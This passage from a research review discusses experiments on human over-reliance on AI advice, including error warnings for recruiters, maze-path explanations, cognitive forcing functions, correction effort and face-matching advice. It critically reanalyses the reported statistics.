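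Full disclosure brought a much larger gain, about three more right decisions in ten than with no disclosure. People still delegated only 58% of their decisions, although they could identify a system that was right 90% of the time. This cost them an average of 147 coins, or almost five right decisions out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and distrust of AI as possible reasons, but did not test them. Overconfidence is plausible, because people in the lie-detection experiment had inflated confidence.

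The scores also did not help people decide when to rely on an AI rather than on themselves. Helpful scores would have led people to delegate less if their own accuracy was higher than they could expect from the AI systems, and more otherwise. Erlei and colleagues compared people with and without scores and found no such shift.

### Warning recruiters that a dashboard can err

An organisation can warn users that its system makes mistakes even if it doesn't know how accurate the system is. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, compared such a warning with a reminder that the user is responsible for the decision. Their 93 participants, mostly psychology students, acted as recruiters. They had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants for a marketing job, then did the same for a job running a psychosocial facility.

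A dashboard, supposedly based on AI, showed a rating of each applicant on its first page. From there, participants could open the applicant's profile, detailed charts and a conversation in which the applicant answered a chatbot's questions about personality. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it failed to recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' profiles. Software recorded the time they spent, their clicks and the pages they visited.

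All participants read instructions for using the dashboard. One group also read that an algorithm had calculated the ratings, that similar systems could make errors and that it was essential to check all relevant information before deciding. Another group read that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the selection and that they would later answer questions about their reasoning. The control group received neither message.

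| | Control | Error warning | Responsibility reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to detailed charts, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds spent on chatbot conversations, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Suitable applicants chosen (of 5), first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen (of 5), second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of decisions (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

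Of 18 measures of checking across the two jobs, four were significantly higher among people who read the warning than in the control group, including the two in the table. But people who read the warning did not choose significantly more suitable applicants. The reminder made people feel more responsible but did not significantly affect their checking or choices.

The extra checking may have failed to help because much of it was in the wrong place, since people who know only that errors occur have to guess where to look. For the second job, the only significant increases were in the use of the chatbot conversations, which could not reveal any of the dashboard's errors. In every group, people visited the main profiles between seven and nine times on average.

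The task also left little room for improvement, since every group chose on average more than four suitable applicants out of five. If the errors had put both overrated applicants in the top five and kept the underrated one out, accepting the top five would have given three suitable ones. Many participants therefore seem to have caught some of the errors without a warning. With about 30 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. The warned group's advantage for the first job was about half that size, so the experiment could easily have missed a real but moderate benefit. For the second job, however, the warned group's average was no higher than the control group's.

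Participants who read the warning rated their own decisions more highly than the control group rated theirs. Two of the four questions behind this self-rating asked whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's ratings unchecked. The self-rating therefore partly measures how much people thought they had checked, and a higher one need not mean that they were overconfident.

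Participants who looked at more profiles chose more suitable applicants, with correlations of about 0.35 to 0.4. As in Malin and colleagues' study of information search, this may be because conscientious people both look at more profiles and judge applicants better. Kupfer and colleagues conclude that organisations should inform users about errors to improve decisions, but their results support only the claim that a warning can increase checking, not that it improves decisions.

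### Why responsibility changed so little

The weak effect of the reminder is surprising, because accountability had reduced over-reliance in Skitka and colleagues' flight simulations. Kupfer and colleagues point to research in which people decided better when responsible for how they reached a decision, but not when responsible only for its outcome. They also suggest that people in any experiment expect to be evaluated, so the control group may have felt responsible too.

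The cost-benefit account offers another explanation. Responsibility makes a mistake worse for people, but they have little reason to look for one if they believe the system is right. Only the other message gave them a reason to doubt it. Both messages told people to verify the ratings, so the instruction alone was apparently not enough.

How people learn about errors may also matter. Kupfer and colleagues cite experiments by Bahner, Manzey and others on industrial process control, in which people who had seen an automated aid fail during training checked it more afterwards. In another flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues, people who were encouraged to verify and had the tendency to follow automation blindly explained to them did better than people who were only prompted to verify. Neither finding comes from hiring, but both suggest that a sentence in the instructions is a weak warning.

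The format of the ratings made even less difference. Half the participants saw a single percentage for each applicant, and the others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. People with the single percentage spent about 40% less time on the first page, where they had less to read, but they checked the other pages just as much and chose about as many suitable applicants. The experiment gives little reason to think that highly summarised scores do harm, although Kupfer and colleagues advise against them.

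### Avoiding a system or checking a recommendation

The lie-detection and delegation experiments show that people can follow fewer wrong recommendations without examining any of them. Someone who learns that an adviser is right one time in five can ignore it without rereading any transcripts. In the delegation experiment, nobody could check an answer before accepting it, but accuracy scores still improved results because they helped people tell good systems from bad ones and pick better systems. Participants did not get better at judging the individual recommendations of any one system.

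Warning people off a system works well when the system is much worse than its users or when a better one is available. It leads to worse decisions when the system is good but imperfect. Suppose a recruiter judges 70 out of 100 applicants correctly and a program judges 80 correctly. If the recruiter stops using the program after hearing about its errors, they avoid following its 20 wrong recommendations but make ten fewer correct decisions.

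A general warning creates a different problem because it applies equally to every recommendation. If the same recruiter keeps using the program but rejects some recommendations at random, they will discard more sound ones than wrong ones, because most are sound, as in the earlier examples. The recruiter can benefit from the warning only by finding evidence of which recommendations are wrong, and the warning doesn't show where to look.

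More specific warnings might help. If the instructions had included a warning that the dashboard sometimes overlooked essential requirements and academic titles, participants would have known to open the profiles and compare them with the job description, and could have skipped the chatbot conversations. Kupfer and colleagues did not test such a warning. Outside the laboratory, nobody has a complete list of a system's faults, and people who look for the known errors may pay less attention to the others.

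## The effort of checking

On the cost-benefit account, warnings, bonuses and accuracy figures only change how much a check seems to be worth. They do not make checking any easier. Designers can also change the effort checking takes, by making errors easier to see or by making people do some work before they accept a recommendation.

### Mazes with a suggested exit

Vasconcelos and colleagues varied both effort and reward in five experiments with 731 crowdworkers. Participants saw a maze with four possible exits and had to find the one reachable from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. Participants practised with feedback and then worked without it.

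The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw how the system had supposedly reached it, in one of four forms:

- Highlighted path: a line drawn on the maze.
- Written path: a list of steps beside the maze, such as "left, up, right".
- Incomplete path: a highlighted path that stopped if the system went through a wall.
- Two-colour path: a highlighted path that turned blue if the system went through a wall.

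When a suggestion was wrong, the path always went through a wall, so each explanation contained proof of the error. But some explanations made the error much easier to find than others.

People who saw only the suggested exit followed more wrong suggestions in the medium mazes than in the small ones. Without a path to inspect, they could check a suggestion only by solving the maze, which takes longer when the maze is larger. The highlighted path made no reliable difference in small or medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest ones, presumably because checking whether a wall crosses the path is much less work than finding a route.

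Larger mazes also make people less likely to be right. Vasconcelos and colleagues kept small mazes only if all six of their testers had solved them, and larger ones only if at least one tester had got them wrong. Someone who doubts their own answer has a good reason to follow the system even if they don't mind the effort. The increase in over-reliance with maze size therefore doesn't prove that people were avoiding work.

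Comparing explanations of the same mazes gives better evidence. In both medium and large mazes, people followed more wrong suggestions with the written path than with the highlighted one, and the written path was no better than giving no explanation. The two contained the same information, but using the written path meant tracing every step on the maze. The comparison is weaker because the researchers recruited the written-path group separately and compared it with people from the first experiment.

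The two-colour path made errors the most obvious, and none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion. Each received three wrong suggestions, so this result rests on only about 45 decisions. It also doesn't show that they chose the right exit, since they still had three others to choose from after rejecting the suggested one.

The fourth experiment added a bonus for correct answers. Its 114 participants solved large mazes for 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, and half of them saw the highlighted path. Both the larger bonus and the path reduced over-reliance. The published estimates (0.93 for the bonus and 2.47 for the path) appear to be in log-odds. If so, someone who would otherwise follow half of the wrong suggestions would follow about 28% with the larger bonus and 8% with the path. Making the check easier therefore seems to have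 helped more than multiplying the bonus by 50. Vasconcelos and colleagues analysed the two effects separately, so it is unclear whether the bonus mattered less once the path made checking easier.

In the last experiment, 76 people repeatedly chose between a maze with only a suggested exit, which paid 100 credits, and one with an explanation, which paid less. The smaller payment changed after each choice to approach the amount that would make the two options equally attractive. In medium mazes, people gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for a written one. The difference was worth only about two cents, but it suggests that people notice how much effort an explanation saves them.

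### Help that makes checking easier

Few real explanations contain proof of an error. Participants who saw heatmaps in the CV-screening experiments, for instance, still had to work out for themselves whether the applicant met the criteria. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on chatbots that companies and other organisations provide, similarly distinguishes cited sources, which make an answer easier to verify, from explanations, which may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to judge.

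People may not check advice even when they have the tools to do so. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people who searched for information with a chatbot, some participants who trusted chatbots accepted answers unchecked although they had fact-checking tools. Others used the chatbot itself to check its answers. Participants also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm manner.

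### Making people think first

Another approach is to stop people from accepting advice too quickly. A cognitive forcing function interrupts a quick decision and makes a person think, such as a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" in medicine. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing functions with 199 crowdworkers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replaced it with a similar-tasting one that had fewer, choosing from about ten options each time.

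A simulated AI system identified the main source of carbohydrates correctly 75% of the time. Otherwise it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another. Some participants saw its suggestions immediately, with an explanation of how much each substitute would reduce carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. Others saw the same suggestions and explanations under one of three forcing designs:

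- On demand: participants had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- Update: participants made their own decision first and could then change it.
- Wait: the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds, during which a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.

The table combines the three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
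|---|---|---|---|
| **When the AI was wrong** | | | |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Whole decision right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| **All meals** | | | |
| Picked the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Whole decision right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance when people chose which ingredient to remove, but they still did much worse with a wrong suggestion than with none. For the whole decision, which also included choosing a substitute, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

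Overall accuracy did not improve, so the gains on wrong suggestions must have come with losses on right ones. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that people picked the right ingredient after about 72% of right suggestions when they saw them immediately, and after about 67% with forcing. Combined with the over-reliance rates of 64% and 48%, this gives a d′ of about 0.2 without forcing and 0.5 with it. Forcing seems to have made people somewhat better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, but also less willing to accept advice. With a system that was right three times out of four, the two effects roughly cancelled out in overall accuracy.

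### Who benefited and who objected

Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but they base this mainly on correlations. In conditions that people trusted less, liked less and found harder, they performed better when the system's suggestions were wrong. On average, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex but not more difficult, and the slightly lower ratings they gave these designs for trust and preference could be due to chance. Better performance may also have lowered trust, because someone who catches a system's mistakes has good reason to trust it less.

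The researchers also divided participants into groups with high and low need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. The groups differed more on the whole decision. Accuracy rose from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6% in the low group, though the low group's increase could be due to chance.

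Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly helps people who already like thinking, and so could widen the gap between them and people who like it less. This would fit Li and Fan's finding that people who like thinking responded more to rewards for correcting bias. But the two groups improved by similar amounts at picking the right ingredient, and analysing them separately doesn't establish that one benefited more. The people who seemed to benefit most also liked forcing least, since trust and preference fell significantly only in their group.

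Without forcing, people high in need for cognition followed 77% of the AI's wrong choices of ingredient, compared with 50% in the low group. The low group was no better at finding the right ingredient, however. Its members more often picked one that was neither the AI's choice nor the correct one, so their lower over-reliance was not a sign of greater caution.

Later work suggests that it matters what kind of thinking a forcing step requires. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review an AI system's plans for writing tasks. Before judging the resulting draft, some had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some had to do both, and a control group did neither.

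The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not increase mental load. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, though, and combining the two may have been ineffective or even harmful. The assumptions question may have worked better because it directs people to places where the system may have misunderstood the task, whereas imagining a different step draws their attention away from the actual plan. The experiment supports Buçinca and colleagues' view that people don't necessarily like the most effective design, but it doesn't support the idea that an effective design must feel burdensome.

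### When correcting an error takes extra work

Forcing makes accepting advice less effortless, but many workplaces do the reverse by asking for extra work only from people who disagree. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied this with 2,784 crowdworkers. Participants looked at tables from company reports and checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted. For each of ten tables, they marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers varied three things independently:

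- Work: half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect, while the others only had to mark it.
- Early quality: the first three figures were either all right or all wrong.
- Money: half could win a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%.

The results come from the last seven tables, where four figures were wrong and three were right. Having to enter the correct value made people mark fewer figures as incorrect. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones.

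The paper's abstract presents this as a harmful effect of extra work and leaves out accuracy. In the simple comparison, people who had to enter corrections were slightly more accurate (68% against 66%, p = 0.028). After adjustment for other characteristics, the requirement made no difference to accuracy.

A general reluctance to reject figures would have lowered accuracy, because most of the figures were wrong. For accuracy to stay level, the fall in the share of right figures that people rejected must have been about a third larger than the rise in the share of wrong figures they accepted. Searching for the correct value may itself have been a useful check, because someone who suspects a figure and then finds the same number in the table learns that the AI was right.

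This trade-off would be more favourable with a more accurate system. Suppose the requirement makes people accept another 3% of the wrong figures and another 4% of the right ones. With Beck and colleagues' mixture of right and wrong figures, accuracy stays the same. If 80% of the figures are right, accuracy rises by 2.6 percentage points. The employer would still miss more errors, which matters if catching them is the reason for having a person check.

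Neither of the other changes had a reliable effect. People checked later figures about equally well whether the first three had been right or wrong, which gives no support to the idea that early errors make people more vigilant. The bonus did not improve accuracy, and allowing for combinations of the three changes did not alter the main results. But the incentive was weak, because someone with an average chance of winning could expect only 7.5p for the whole task, or less than a penny per table. In the maze experiment, the larger bonus was 50 cents for every correct answer.

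Lack of knowledge also limited what effort could achieve. Participants caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for reporting emissions. They spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 seconds on right ones.

### Sceptics and error detection

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about AI and automation. Their attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. People with a more negative view of AI accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues conclude that employers should consider such attitudes when deciding who reviews an AI system's output.

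But the sceptics also rejected more right figures, and the task favoured them because four of the seven figures were wrong. Someone who rejected all seven unread would have been right 57% of the time, compared with 43% for accepting them all. If a sceptic rejects an extra 10% of the right figures and an extra 10% of the wrong ones, their accuracy in this task rises by 1.4 percentage points. With a system that is right 80% of the time, it would fall by six points. The results show that sceptics miss fewer errors, but not that they are better at telling right figures from wrong ones. They also don't show that making someone more sceptical would have the same effect, because the researchers measured attitudes and did not change them.

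### Advice on request

On-demand advice, one of the forcing designs in the meal experiment, should encourage people to think for themselves because they have to ask for the recommendation. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this separately in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. Participants in Germany decided whether two photographs showed the same person. The advice came from a real face-recognition program that was right on 92.5% of the pairs.

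In the first experiment, 80 people saw the program's answer automatically for half of the pairs and could request it with a keypress for the rest. They requested it only 26.5% of the time. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. When the program was right, people did slightly better if they saw its answer automatically. When it was wrong, they did somewhat better if they had to ask, but the difference was not significant. The program was wrong on only three pairs in every 40, so there could have been too few errors to detect a real benefit from having to ask.

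People who asked for advice followed it more often than people who saw it automatically. Kokje and colleagues infer that people asked when they were unsure, and so had little basis for rejecting the advice. The students in the dot experiments behaved similarly, asking mostly about hard images and then usually agreeing with the advice. When people had to ask, they saw less advice, but they were not more critical of the advice they requested.

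When the program was wrong, people did much better on pairs for which they had not asked for advice. They probably found those pairs easier, so the difference isn't evidence that asking for advice caused the errors.

In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the program's answer. For half of the pairs, they also saw a score for how similar the faces were, and for the other half they had to request it. They requested it for 12% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, which suggests that they sometimes sensed an error. After requesting it, they agreed with the program less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were no more accurate overall.

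The score was a poor aid to checking because it came from the same calculation as the answer. It could reveal a borderline case, but not which features of the faces differed. Kokje and colleagues cite a paper by Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, *You can only verify when you know the answer*, in which feature-based explanations reduced over-reliance for easy decisions but not for hard ones. The maze results showed the opposite. This may be because anyone can see that a line through a maze crosses a wall, even if they can't solve the maze, whereas a list of influential features helps only people who already know roughly what the answer should be.

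### Advice only after a disagreement

In the third face-matching experiment, 86 people judged some pairs alone, some with the program's answer visible from the start, and others under a conditional design. In the conditional design, they answered first, saw the program's answer only if it differed from their own, and could then change their answer. The table shows the results with advice as percentages of all decisions.

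| | Advice from the start | Advice only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Saw wrong advice and followed it | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the same mistake as the program, so saw no advice | – | 1.9% |
| Saw right advice and rejected it | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Right final answer | 92.3% | 93.2% |

The difference in final accuracy between the two designs could be due to chance. Kokje and colleagues report lower over-reliance under the conditional design, but the comparison in the first row is misleading. The 2.1% over-reliance rate with advice from the start includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. Under the conditional design, those people never see the advice, so they are left out of the rate. Including them raises agreement with the program's errors to 2.8%, higher than with advice from the start.

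The conditional design shows how well people resolve disagreements once they have formed their own view. They switched to the program's answer 59% of the time when it was right and 16% of the time when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 1.2. They were fairly good at recognising when to switch, but generally reluctant to do so. Those who kept a right answer against wrong advice were also more confident than those who gave up a wrong answer for right advice. The design's main weakness is that it cannot catch errors that the person and the program share.

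### Whether accepting or rejecting takes more effort

Extra effort can encourage or discourage scrutiny depending on which choice requires it. Consider a yes-or-no decision in which a right answer earns a bonus B. Someone thinks that a recommendation has a probability q of being wrong. Accepting it takes effort worth a, and rejecting it takes effort worth b. Rejecting is worthwhile if

q > ½ + (b − a) / (2B)

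With a bonus of 10 cents, and if accepting and rejecting take equal effort, the person should reject any recommendation that is more likely wrong than right. If rejecting means entering a correction, which they would pay 2 cents to avoid, they will reject only when the chance of an error exceeds 60%. If instead accepting means writing a justification that takes as much effort as the correction, the threshold falls to 40%. With a bonus of a dollar, the thresholds are 51% and 49%, so the difference in effort matters less when the stakes are higher.

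When following advice and overriding it take different amounts of effort, the difference also affects whether people look for errors, since they have little reason to investigate a suspicion they would be unwilling to act on. A loan officer who must write a report to override an algorithm may therefore stop examining its recommendations. If the report is required for following the algorithm instead, the officer may start rejecting sound recommendations to save time.

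Work that comes before the choice has a different effect. When people answer before seeing the advice, as in the update design, they already have an alternative if they reject it. This removes much of the work of disagreeing when there are many possible answers. A delay takes the same time whether people accept or reject the recommendation, but it leads to scrutiny only if they use it to examine the case. The highlighted maze path made suggestions easier to check, so people could reject wrong ones more easily, and it gave them no new reason to reject right ones.

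Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people judge whether each figure is right and another group correct the figures flagged as wrong. Rejecting a figure would then take the first group no more work than accepting it. But that group would no longer search for the correct value, and the search may have stopped some people from rejecting figures that were right. An employer could instead have everyone enter the value from the table before seeing the AI's, but this would take up much of the time that the system was supposed to save.

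Buçinca and colleagues propose using cognitive forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, for example when the AI is uncertain. That would save time and annoy users less. But like a bonus tied to low confidence, it would not address mistakes the AI makes with high confidence.
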